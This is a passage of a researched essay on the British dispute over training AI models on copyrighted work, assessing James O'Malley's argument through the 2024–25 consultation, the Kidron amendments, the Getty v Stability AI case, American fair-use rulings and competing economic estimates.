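# James O'Malley on AI training and copyright in the United Kingdom

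## The British dispute over training AI on copyrighted work

James O'Malley is a British freelance journalist who writes about politics and technology in his newsletter, *Odds and Ends of History*. In *Britain seems to have taken the worst possible position*, an essay that appears to date from April 2026, he concludes that Britain's only credible choice is to let AI companies train their models on copyrighted work.

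British governments have been trying to settle that question since 2021. Rights-holders, the people and firms that own copyright, are often publishers or record labels rather than the writers or musicians who made the work. They generally want licensing, which would require developers to get the owner's permission, and usually pay for it, before training on a work. AI developers want an exception for text and data mining (TDM) that would let them copy works without asking. TDM means copying and analysing large amounts of material by computer, in this dispute mainly to train AI models. The dispute peaked in 2025, with a newspaper campaign called Make It Fair and a long fight in Parliament over the Data (Use and Access) Bill. O'Malley's main statement came after both, and he mentions neither.

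### Why training involves copying

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something and leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use. It still matters to a developer who only wants a model to learn the patterns of English, because the process involves copying the works. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes that process. Someone first assembles a dataset, often using software that crawls the web. The developer downloads it, which puts a local copy of each work on the company's machines. Engineers then remove duplicates and junk, break text into short units that software can handle as numbers, and may compress images. During training, the model predicts the next word or a missing word in a sentence, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) in response. The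 finished model does not normally store the works as a database would, but it can memorise a text that appears often enough in the data.

British law treats storing a work in any medium as copying it, so a developer that downloads a novel in Britain infringes copyright unless the owner has licensed the copy or an exception applies. The exception closest to AI training is section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, added in 2014. It allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, provided that the sole purpose is non-commercial research and the copy carries an acknowledgement where possible. A contract cannot remove this right, but the researcher infringes copyright by passing the copy to anyone else, or using it for another purpose, without the owner's consent. The exception clearly covers a university group counting words in old newspapers,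 but it does not cover a company training a model it intends to sell.

Some developers have also cited section 28A, which covers temporary copies such as those in a web browser's cache. It applies only if the copy is transient or incidental, is an essential part of a technological process, and has no economic significance of its own. A dataset that a company keeps and trains on seems unlikely to meet these conditions.

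People disagree about how unclear the law is. O'Malley writes that Britain has no "settled legal regime" for TDM, and ministers have called the law "disputed". Maher reported in *News titles from Guardian to Daily Mail unite in opposition* (2025) that Oli Duff, editor of the *i Paper*, thought this "disingenuous" and told his readers that the law was clear. Duff seems to be right about commercial training carried out in Britain. Ministers accepted that such copying requires a licence unless an exception applies, and section 29A does not apply. The law is less clear on other questions, such as whether a heavily compressed version of a picture still counts as a copy, or what British law can do about copying abroad, where the large developers say they train. O'Malley complains of legal uncertainty for companies in Britain, but he could make the stronger complaint that the law is fairly certain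 and against them.

### The consultation of 2024–25

An earlier attempt at a wider exception had failed. After a consultation in 2021, the previous government decided to allow TDM for any commercial purpose, with no way for owners to refuse, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya recalled in *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). Ministers dropped the plan after what another law firm, Reed Smith, in *UK Government launches consultation on AI and copyright*, described as intense lobbying from the creative industries. The Labour government tried again with a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out four options:

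- Option 0: leave copyright law as it is.
- Option 1: require a licence for all AI training on copyrighted work, and stop firms that serve British users from avoiding the rule by training elsewhere.
- Option 2: create a broad TDM exception, open to commercial users, with few or no restrictions.
- Option 3: create a TDM exception with an opt-out. Developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access unless its owner had reserved the rights, and they would have to be more open about what they trained on.

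Ministers preferred option 3. They thought option 1 would drive AI development out of Britain, perhaps without producing many more licences, and that option 2 would leave rights-holders with neither control nor payment. Under option 3, they expected owners of more valuable material, such as news publishers, to reserve their rights and sell licences, while developers used the large amount of less valuable material whose owners had not objected, without a licence. The European Union already had a similar rule.

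The government promised not to introduce the exception without effective ways to opt out and transparency from developers, and it admitted that the tools for opting out were not ready. The most common tool, robots.txt, is a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers to keep away. It applies to a site rather than to a single song or photograph. An owner could not use it to let a crawler index the site for search while refusing to let the same crawler gather material for AI training, and it does not cover copies of the work on other people's sites.

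Both sides criticised the plan. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella body for writers, illustrators and others, told the government that opting out would be "impossible" for large volumes of work. UK Music, the music industry's lobby group, objected on principle that consent must be "obtained, never assumed". Several developers worried instead that opting out would become so easy that the exception would free almost no work for training. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reviewed these replies in 2026 and could not tell which would happen. If many owners opted out, developers in Britain would still need licences for much of the work they wanted. If opting out proved too hard, the result would look like option 2.

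O'Malley calls the choice binary. The best support for this in the official papers is probably that the compromise tends to move towards one extreme or the other. How far it moves depends on how good the opt-out tools are, though, and the department thought they were improving.

The government received 11,520 responses to its consultation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reported that 88% of those who used the online survey wanted licences in all cases, 7% wanted no change, 3% chose the government's preferred option and 0.5% chose the broad exception. When officials later added the preferences of people who had replied by email, support for licences in all cases fell to 81% and support for no change rose to 10%, while support for the government's preferred option stayed at 3%.

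These numbers show how thoroughly the creative industries had mobilised, but they do not measure public opinion. Most responses came from rights-holders and creative workers, and more than 3,000 followed templates that interested organisations and individuals had circulated. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured option 2 or 3. The 88% also overstates support for new copyright law. Many who picked option 1 were content with existing law and wanted help enforcing it, above all through training transparency, a duty on developers to disclose which works they had trained on or how they had obtained them.

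### Make It Fair

On the last day of the consultation, 25 February 2025, almost every national daily newspaper in Britain gave its front page and website home page to the same message. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, launched the campaign. Its backers included the PPA, a publishers' body, and the BPI, a recorded-music association, according to Printweek's *'Tech giants should not profit from stolen content'*. The *Guardian*, the *Sun* and the *Daily Mirror* took part. The *Financial Times* was one of the few that did not, though its policy chief had already told Parliament that the plan would be "a huge mistake". A code on the covers led readers to a page where they could write to their MP.

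More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Damon Albarn, joined in on the same day by putting their names to a silent album. Its twelve track titles form the sentence "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI ..."

The campaigners claimed that AI firms were already scraping creative work from the internet without permission or payment, and that the government was about to make this legal. In their launch statement, carried in ALPSP's *Make it Fair* (2025), they called generative AI an "existential threat" to industries that generate over £120 billion a year. Their demands were more modest. Owen Meredith, the News Media Association's chief executive, wanted the government to affirm that what he called Britain's existing "gold-standard copyright laws" apply to AI, add transparency requirements, and make sure creators could secure payment.

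The covers warned that big tech would get British work "without our permission or payment", but left out the opt-out. The organisers did mention it on the campaign's web page, the News Media Association's *AI is profiting from human creativity*, where they objected that it would leave creators to police their own work. That version of the argument is fairer, and reasonable given the state of the tools. The £120 billion figure also needs care, because it measures what the whole sector produces, not what AI training might cost it. O'Malley also points out that the official definition of the creative industries includes IT services and software companies.

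### The Kidron amendments

The Data (Use and Access) Bill dealt mostly with matters other than copyright, such as digital identity checks and reform of the data protection regulator. Beeban Kidron, a film-maker who sits in the House of Lords as a crossbencher (a member of no party), used it to press the case for rights-holders. Her first amendments, which went furthest, would have made AI companies comply with UK copyright law wherever they were based, and disclose their web crawlers and training data. Peers passed them by 145 votes to 126, against the government's wishes, as Alliance News reported in *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI* (2025).

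The government removed the clauses in a Commons committee in March. In May the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins tried to restore them and lost by 287 votes to 88, according to Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright*.

Kidron returned with a narrower demand, for disclosure. Lockheart's *House of Lords votes to require companies to reveal material* (2025) describes an open letter to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, in which more than 400 artists supported the cause. Her new version, amendment 49B in the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, covered any AI service that had a significant number of British users or was aimed at them. It would have required ministers to make regulations, with a draft due within twelve months. These would have obliged operators to publish information about their training data, give copyright owners a way to identify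 every individual work of theirs that had been used, and name their crawlers, along with the company behind each one and its purpose. The regulations could have been enforced with fines.

Peers passed amendment 49B on 12 May by 272 votes to 125. Two days later the Commons rejected it by 297 to 168 (Beyond the Vote, *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM*, 2025). The stated reason was that it would involve charges on public funds. The Commons claims final authority over taxing and spending, and by convention the Lords do not insist on an amendment that MPs have rejected on that ground.

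The Lords can propose a different amendment instead, and they proposed 49D. It dropped most of the detail and would have required "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" from which owners could identify the use of their works and how a developer had obtained them. It also gave ministers more time to draft regulations, until six months after a report on AI and copyright that the government had by then agreed to write. The Lords passed it on 19 May by 287 to 118, a larger majority than before, as Complete Music Update noted in *Government should have “leapt at opportunity” to save creative industries says Kidron* (2025). The Commons rejected this amendment too, on the same financial ground.

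Amendment 49F would have required even less: a ministerial statement on the scale and effects of infringement, and a draft bill on transparency, both within three months of the report. Peers passed it, in what Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms 'ping pong' continues* counted as their fourth challenge to the government. This time the Commons replied that the statement was unnecessary and the timetable inappropriate. According to Westminster Brief's transcripts, the minister Chris Bryant told MPs that under the government's bill "not a single word of copyright law will have changed". That was true, but it did not answer the complaint that copyright owners cannot enforce existing law if they cannot find out whether a developer has copied their work.

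On 4 June the bill was at risk of falling, which can happen when both Houses insist on incompatible positions. In the debate, published as Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reason* (2025), the minister in the Lords warned peers that they were "trying to collapse a Bill" that also contained help for bereaved parents and new offences against intimate deepfakes. Kidron replied that the choice lay with the Commons, where MPs could accept her amendment, offer an alternative or let the bill die, and the Lords insisted on their position.

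MPs then offered some concessions. The government would publish its report and an economic impact assessment within nine months of the Act instead of twelve, with a progress statement at six. The report would have to cover enforcement, including enforcement by a regulator, and AI systems from outside the UK.

Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer, made one more attempt with an amendment that would have put a disclosure duty directly into the 1988 Act, exempting works the developer had licensed. The Houses agreed the bill on 11 June without any such duty. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025), called what remained "much watered down reporting obligations".

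Most of this fight was about disclosure, whereas O'Malley's essay is about permission to train. A government could permit training, as he wants, and still require developers to disclose what they trained on, as Kidron wanted. The government's own option 3 combined an exception with transparency. O'Malley does not discuss that combination, so it is unclear from his essay whether he would accept it.

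### Policy since the Act

In May 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, indicated that he no longer favoured the opt-out, the government's preferred option, according to Computing's *Lords Data Bill amendment challenge to government AI plans*. The government made the change official on 18 March 2026, when it published the report and the impact assessment that the Act required. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that a broad exception with opt-out "is no longer the government's preferred way forward".

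The government did not choose a replacement. Officials cited the strength of opposition, gaps in the evidence about how copyright affects AI in Britain, and court cases still running in other countries. They proposed to gather more evidence and work with industry on best practice for transparency, with legislation only a possibility. They would leave the licensing market alone for now and would not change the law on models from abroad. Ministers also announced a review of how creators can control the use of their work online.

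O'Malley says the government "decided to… not make a decision". This is a fair description of the report, but the indecision favours the creative industries. The existing law stays in force, and it requires a licence for commercial training in Britain, which is most of what they asked for in the consultation. They still lack the transparency that would help them use that law.

Later in the year, Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* called for a statutory duty on AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. It collected the 10,000 signatures that oblige the government to reply. On 27 August 2026, the government replied that its review of creator control was under way and would cover technical standards and best practice on transparency. It was considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide, and the review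 would inform whether a legal duty was appropriate. The government repeated that it would not change copyright law until it was confident that the changes would work for the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy.

Ministers gave no date for a decision. Unless they have acted since August, Britain in December 2026 has no copyright exception for commercial text and data mining, no general duty on AI developers to be transparent about training, and no preferred option for reform.

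## Whether British restrictions could protect British work

O'Malley grants that creators have reason to feel aggrieved when a company scrapes their work. But he doubts that a restrictive British law would help them, because developers can train on the same work in another country.

### The argument from jurisdiction

His argument has seven steps:

1. Copyright works across borders because about 180 countries have agreed to recognise it, through treaties such as the Berne Convention of 1886 and a World Intellectual Property Organisation treaty of 1996.
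2. No such agreement covers TDM.
3. Japan, Singapore and the United States all allow AI training on copyrighted work, in varying degrees.
4. British books, films and songs are available in those countries.
5. Developers can therefore train on British work there, whatever British law requires.
6. Britain, a middle power, cannot persuade those countries to change. The United States and China are competing to lead in AI, and if they did agree to restrict training, other countries could attract investment by staying permissive.
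7. British restrictions would therefore not keep British work out of AI models.

O'Malley also argues that even if Britain could somehow shield every British work from training, its creative industries sell to the whole world, so AI would still change what their customers buy and how their competitors produce it.

The first two premises need some correction. Under the Berne Convention, each member country gives foreign authors the protection it gives its own. A British novelist therefore has American copyright in the United States, subject to American exceptions. This supports O'Malley's argument, because it means that training is subject to the law of the country where the copying happens. Lawyers call this principle territoriality.

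But Article 9(2) of the convention allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the author. A government could complain that a very broad training exception breaks this rule, though the wording is vague and such a complaint would probably take years.

Premise 3 is sound for Japan and Singapore. Japan's copyright statute allows anyone, including companies, to copy works for data analysis unless the copying would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. Singapore has a similar exception for anyone with lawful access to the work. American law is much less settled.

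### A British novel in an American model

Suppose a London publisher sells a British novel as an ebook in the United States. A developer in California buys a copy, trains a language model on it, and offers the model to people in Britain.

| Step | Governing law | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer copies the ebook and trains on it in California | American | Depends on whether a court finds fair use |
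| A company in Leeds downloads the finished model | British | No infringement, on the High Court's present view |
| A reader in Leeds asks the model about the plot and gets an answer in fresh words | British, for what reaches Leeds | Probably no infringement, since copyright leaves ideas free |
| The model gives that reader several pages of the novel word for word | British, for what reaches Leeds | Probably infringement, wherever the training took place |

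If the developer had trained the model in Manchester, it would have needed a licence. Because it trained the model in California, the novelist's British copyright does not apply to the training, which is the step O'Malley's argument concerns. British law does apply once the product reaches Britain.

The issue in the last row has already come up elsewhere in Europe. An adviser to the European Union's top court thinks Google may be responsible when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

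### Getty Images v Stability AI

The High Court considered the second row in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued the London developer in 2023, alleging that it had used millions of Getty's images to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Getty originally claimed that the training itself infringed its copyright. By the trial it accepted that it had no evidence of training in Britain, and it abandoned that claim and another about the generator's output, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* records. The judge later required the court's order to state that she had not ruled on the training claim, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The case therefore gives nobody permission to train in Britain. It does support O'Malley's fifth premise, since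 even a London company could keep its training outside British copyright law by doing it abroad.

That left a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns people who deal in infringing goods rather than those who make them. For example, a wholesaler who knowingly imports unlicensed copies of a novel to sell in Britain infringes copyright if printing them in Britain would have been an infringement. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was a similar import, because making the model's weights would have infringed Getty's copyright if Stability had done it in Britain (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

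Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted part of this on 4 November 2025. The Act refers to importing an "article", and she held that an article can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), so software can count. But Getty lost on this point because she also held that a model "which does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy (quoted in Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

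In December the judge let Getty appeal. Getty argues that a model can be an "infringing copy" even if it contains no actual copy, and Tobitt (2025) reports the judge's view that the question has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* confirms that the case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The ruling appears to be pending.

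If Getty wins, developers could still train on unlicensed British work in California, but they might infringe copyright by supplying the resulting model in Britain. If Getty loses, Parliament could still widen the definition of an infringing copy. O'Malley does not consider that the reach of British law depends partly on the wording of a British statute. But the import rule is harder to apply to a chatbot that runs on servers abroad and sends British users only its answers than to a model that customers download.

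### How settled American law is

O'Malley lists the United States among countries that have "enshrined" permissive rules. Japan and Singapore have written such rules into statute, but the United States has fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. They tend to favour uses they consider transformative, meaning those that add something new instead of replacing the original.

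Two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers in June 2025, for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model on books was fair use, and "spectacularly" transformative. He also found that building a general library of pirated books was not fair use, and the parties later settled. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria thought training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in most cases. He worried that a model could flood the market with competing books and so weaken the incentive to write them, even if no single output copied anything. Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of such harm, according to a summary of the rulings by Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah.

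The first American appeal ruling on AI training went against the developer. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search tool to rival the legal database Westlaw, using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed the copyright of Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters. Dave Hansen criticised the decision as a disservice to fair use in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

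That description probably limits its effect. Ross used a company's material to compete directly with it, and a general chatbot competes less directly with the sources of its material. However, the *New York Times* makes a similar complaint against OpenAI. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) explains that the newspaper argues the California rulings should not apply to its case because the authors in those cases had not shown that AI output competed with their work.

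The American government has taken OpenAI's side. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, the Department of Justice treats training and output as separate uses. The department argues that training cannot replace the original in the market because it shows nothing to the public, and that a court can deal separately with any output that reproduces an article. It called Judge Chhabria's theory of market harm "deeply flawed". It pointed out that the young Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and that nobody thinks she owed him money whenever she published.

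The comparison is a good illustration of the department's point about learning, but Judge Chhabria was concerned about scale. A model might produce enough books to flood a market, which Didion could not do.

The brief is advisory and does not bind the court, as Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) notes. It also surprised key federal agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*. Copyright owners and others have brought nearly 200 lawsuits against AI companies, and very few had ended by September, according to Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI’s training of LLMs*.

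O'Malley wrote before the appeal ruling and the brief, but after the California decisions, and "enshrined" was already too strong a word. If other courts adopt Judge Chhabria's view, developers in California will need licences for British novels too, because American copyright protects them. Premise 5 would then depend on countries such as Japan and Singapore. It could still be true, since one permissive country with enough computing power is sufficient, but moving existing training out of California would cost far more than choosing not to start training in Manchester.

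The brief is better evidence for premise 6. The Department of Justice told the court that compulsory licensing would disadvantage American companies against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property. A government that argues this against American newspapers seems unlikely to sign a treaty restricting training.

### Conditions on access to the British market

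A critic could accept the first six premises and still reject the conclusion. Britain could let developers sell AI models there only if they had followed British copyright rules, wherever they did the training. Similarly, it cannot control how a foreign company builds cars, but it can ban the sale of unsafe ones in Britain. Baroness Kidron's first amendments and part of the government's licensing option took this approach to AI models.

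In March 2025, Jacques and Savirimuthu examined those amendments in *Written evidence submitted To the Data (Use and Access) Public Bill Committee*. The data protection regulator would have enforced them, with fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Copyright owners could also have sued for damages or an injunction. The two academics thought the threat of enforcement might push developers towards licensing, even though the fines would not go to copyright owners.

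They also saw problems with the new duties, which could conflict with copyright because it would remain territorial even if the duties did not. The duties would apply to small firms and open-source projects as well as to the largest developers. Finally, they thought a full list of works and owners would be impractical, because copyright arises without registration and ownership records are poor.

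Onward, a centre-right think tank that wants a broad TDM exception, makes a stronger legal objection. It argues that excluding models that do not follow British rules would breach the Berne Convention, because a state may not make copyright rules for acts beyond its borders. This objection is reasonable against a law that declares training in California an infringement of British copyright, but weaker against a condition on sales in Britain, which regulates what a company does there. The import rule for unlicensed books already works in much the same way.

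The European Union has adopted a mild version of such a condition. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies releasing new general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. According to the Act's preamble, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place. The main American chatbots have remained available in the EU. This is probably the best evidence that a government can influence training outside its borders. However, the EU is a much larger market than Britain, and it is too early to say how strictly developers respect the opt-outs.

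Onward objects on practical grounds that developers might withhold their products. Before the Getty judgment, it warned that British users could lose ChatGPT and Gemini if the court applied British copyright to models from abroad. Technology companies do sometimes withdraw services. After Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there. Google instead negotiated a payment and kept news in its search results.

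Whether a developer would leave Britain probably depends on what Britain required. Developers usually sell much the same model everywhere, so if Britain required licences for everything in the training data, a developer would have to clear the rights for its worldwide model or train a separate one for Britain, and leaving could be cheaper. If Britain required only what the EU already does, compliance would cost little extra and a threat to leave would be hard to believe. Britain could therefore probably secure some disclosure and respect for opt-outs, but it is much less likely to secure universal licensing.

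### Whether the choice is binary

O'Malley compares the copyright debate to the argument over the Irish border after Brexit. Britain could put a customs and regulatory border between Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic, or in the Irish Sea, between Northern Ireland and the rest of the United Kingdom. Politicians spent years on schemes that seemed to avoid the choice. In his view, even the Windsor Framework, which eventually calmed the dispute, only obscured the choice, because Northern Ireland in practice stayed in the EU's single market for goods. He thinks Britain faces an equally simple choice between restricting AI training and permitting it.

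O'Malley sees only two options because any decision will make many people extremely unhappy. That means every option has drawbacks, but there can still be more than two. The Irish case was close to binary because the border had to go in one of two places. Rules on AI training can differ over who may copy, whether owners can refuse, whether anyone pays and what developers must disclose.

An opt-out is a middle position that some of O'Malley's allies accept. Onward prefers a broad exception but thinks an opt-out could work if it relied on simple existing tools such as robots.txt. In Proskauer's *Q&A* (2026), Oliver Howley, a lawyer at the firm who advises AI companies, says the industry wants an opt-out. He cites the EU's rule as evidence that a legislature can write one coherently. But Jacques and Savirimuthu report "compelling arguments" that the EU never meant its exception to cover AI development.

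O'Malley could have made a better argument, which is that a British opt-out covering only training in Britain would have the same weakness as a ban. The developer in California could ignore the novelist's opt-out unless Britain also made honouring it a condition of selling the model here. A transparency duty that covered only training in Britain would likewise reveal little about models from abroad. Britain therefore does face one yes-or-no question, which is whether to put conditions on models trained elsewhere. In March 2026 the government chose not to for now, and O'Malley's essay does not consider such conditions.

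His essay's title calls Britain's current position the worst possible. His reasoning seems to be that developers face legal risk if they train in Britain, so they train elsewhere and use British work anyway, and Britain loses the industry without protecting its creators. There is some evidence that legal risk leads developers to train elsewhere. Howley reports that Proskauer's clients already consider copyright rules when deciding where to locate and invest, and Onward notes that none of the most prominent language models are trained in Britain.

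But on O'Malley's premises an explicit ban would be at least as bad, since it too would drive training abroad without protecting anyone. The government is following what Chambers and Partners call a "wait and see" strategy. Unlike a ban, this has the benefit that the Court of Appeal and the American courts may soon settle points on which O'Malley's argument depends. The drawback of waiting is that developers are choosing where to build now.

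## The economic case for permitting training, and the dispute over licensing

O'Malley considers his second reason for permitting training the more important one. He thinks the legal risk of training in Britain, besides driving AI companies abroad, slows the use of AI in ordinary British businesses and the country's economic growth.

### Where developers train and where they hire

Developers avoid training in Britain. The UK government's impact assessment of March 2026 reports that officials know of no frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) being trained in a British data centre. British companies developed about 11% of the world's notable AI models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. Officials think copyright is probably one cause, but they also point to energy costs and the supply of computing power. In a survey, about one in three British AI start-ups said they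 were considering moving abroad. More than a quarter cited better funding or a larger market as the reason, and more than a tenth cited regulation.

O'Malley's main example is Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He wrote that ministers and Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, were trying to persuade the company to move its headquarters to London. Anthropic had fallen out with the American government after refusing to let the military use its technology for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. O'Malley thought it would be much less likely to come if training its models in Britain could "land the company in hot water".

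The reported offer was more modest than a new headquarters. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that civil servants had sketched out proposals ranging from a larger London office to a second stock-market listing. Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London* describes the same two ideas.

Shehadi (2026), in *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*, reported that Anthropic announced a larger London office on 16 April 2026, with space for 800 people, when it employed just over 200 in the city. The lease covers 158,000 square feet, which CoStar News' *British Land and RLAM sign AI pioneer Anthropic* (2026) calls substantially more than 800 people need. OpenAI took a London office for 544 people in the same week, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in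 2027*. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, describes local start-ups as squeezed by the American companies' growth.

Both companies made these announcements about a month after the government dropped its plan for a TDM exception. Copyright does not seem to have put them off, probably because researchers can design a model in London and train it on computers in another country. Google DeepMind already works this way. Anthropic could have done the same even if it had moved its headquarters, so O'Malley's example does not show that Britain needs an exception to attract AI companies.

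Data centres are a better example for O'Malley. In April OpenAI also halted a large data centre project in north-east England. Shehadi reports that it abandoned the project because of high energy costs and concerns about future copyright law, while RTÉ reports that OpenAI was only "pausing" it. Britain may therefore have lost a major investment because of copyright, though energy costs alone might have been enough to halt the project.

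*Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in August to spend $45 billion over six years renting computing capacity from Nscale, a London company. The computers will be in West Virginia.

### Ordinary businesses

O'Malley also argues that legal uncertainty affects companies that only want to use AI. He cites the Treasury Select Committee, a group of MPs, which found that unclear liability is a problem for financial firms. But liability covers much more than copyright, including who pays when an AI system gives a customer bad advice.

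Surveys suggest that copyright deters few businesses from adopting AI. In Office for National Statistics data, about 3% of firms named regulation as a barrier, and 37% of those mentioned copyright risk, or about 1% of all firms. Separate government research found that the main barriers were having no identified need for AI and lacking the skills to use it. The share of firms using AI rose from 16% to 25% during 2025 under existing law.

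Most businesses that use AI have little reason to worry about training, because they use models that others have trained. Firms that fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of material, have more at stake. A company in Leeds that wanted to fine-tune a model on thousands of engineering articles would need licences for them, and unlike Anthropic it might struggle to move the work abroad. Officials accept that this may hurt small firms more than large American developers, but say they need more evidence.

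Microsoft makes a similar case in its *written evidence (AIC0012)* to a House of Lords committee, asking for clear assurance that businesses may analyse online content they can lawfully access. Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) also considers uncertainty about copyright a barrier to developing and adopting generative AI. O'Malley's argument would be stronger if he relied on smaller firms instead of Anthropic.

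### The £510 billion estimate

To show how large the benefit could be, O'Malley cites a study by the consultancy Public First, and he discloses that Microsoft commissioned it. The study estimates that AI could add £510 billion to GDP in 2035 under the most permissive rules and £290 billion under the most restrictive.

Public First surveyed about 1,000 businesses and modelled how much AI could help with the tasks that make up people's jobs. It then estimated how far each use depends on fine-tuning, on a company's own models or on looking up outside material, and reduced the estimated benefit to reflect the costs, delays and legal uncertainty it expected under each set of rules.

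Copyright policy is supposed to account for £220 billion of the £510 billion a year, since AI would provide the other £290 billion even under the strictest rules. That is 43% of the total, although another passage of the study puts the possible loss at 25%. O'Malley describes £510 billion as a boost to GDP of about 15%, so the part that depends on copyright would be a boost of about 6.5%.

Even £220 billion probably overstates what Britain would gain by changing its present law. In the strictest scenario, commercial users need a licence, much as they do now, but Public First also assumes that British businesses would get new AI models later than EU businesses and that everyday AI products would work less well in Britain. Those problems could result from new restrictions on imported models or on how AI products use content, but not from a rule that only governs training in Britain.

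The study also weakens O'Malley's claim that the choice is binary. An exception with an opt-out and transparency requirements would cost £60 billion compared with the most permissive rules. AI would therefore contribute £450 billion, and Britain would keep £160 billion of the £220 billion gain.

Officials produced a much lower estimate. Using work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, they calculated that all AI adoption might add £55–140 billion to the British economy in 2030. Public First's figure for copyright alone is higher than that, though it is for 2035. AI may turn out to be worth far more than either estimate, but ministers would still not know how much of the gain depends on British copyright law.

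### Oliver and Ohlbaum's objections

The News Media Association and two publishing bodies paid the consultancy Oliver and Ohlbaum to review this study and two others that favour an exception. The News Media Association's *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law* (2026) summarises its objections:

- The studies treat copyright as the main limit on AI growth, and neglect skills, computing power, energy and land.
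- They leave out losses to the creative industries, so they cannot show whether Britain would gain overall or whether money would merely move from British rights-holders to American technology companies.
- They ignore the growing market for licences and assume without evidence that it cannot expand.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, had commissioned one of the other studies. Its reply, *Oliver & Ohlbaum’s attack on UK AI sector research* (2026), argues that the studies only set out to estimate particular effects, which the government could then include in a full assessment. It also denies that they ignore other limits on growth. Public First, for instance, started from the amount of TDM that businesses already do, which reflects today's energy prices and skills.

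The trade body is right that a study of one effect can be useful, but then nobody should present £220 billion as the net benefit to Britain. Starting the model from present activity also does not show whether there would be enough affordable electricity and computing power for the extra growth it predicts.

The second objection matters less if Public First's figure is roughly right. Public First left out the extra licensing income that stricter rules would bring because it considered this unlikely to make up the loss. The creative industries produced £146 billion in 2024, so even their entire output would not cover £220 billion. But if the true gain from an exception is a tenth as large, losses to creators could outweigh it.

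The potential size of those losses depends partly on which businesses count as creative. O'Malley puts the creative industries at 5.5% of the economy, and in a footnote gives 1.4% for a narrower cultural sector. The official figure of £146 billion for the creative industries includes £62 billion from IT, software and computer services, some of it produced by AI developers. Excluding that £62 billion leaves £84 billion, about 3.4% of the economy.

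This is probably a better measure than either of O'Malley's. His lower figure is equivalent to about £35 billion, less than the combined £48 billion from advertising and from film, television, radio and photography.

### What the government's assessment concludes

O'Malley relies on the UK government's impact assessment for two of his main claims. Officials compared the four options from the consultation but did not put a monetary value on the costs and benefits, or choose between them. They expected roughly the following:

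| Option | Effect on AI | Effect on the creative industries |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Copyright continues to hold back the training of general-purpose models and could slow other uses | Licensing grows, at a pace that depends on foreign law and on tools that block scraping |
| Licences in all cases, including for imported models | Costs rise, and some foreign developers may delay or withdraw their products | Licensing income may rise, unless developers withdraw |
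| Broad exception | The most helpful option for the AI sector, though energy costs could still deter training | Licensing income and the incentive to invest may fall |
| Exception with opt-out | Better than today but less helpful than a broad exception | Uncertain, depending on how many owners opt out and whether developers comply |

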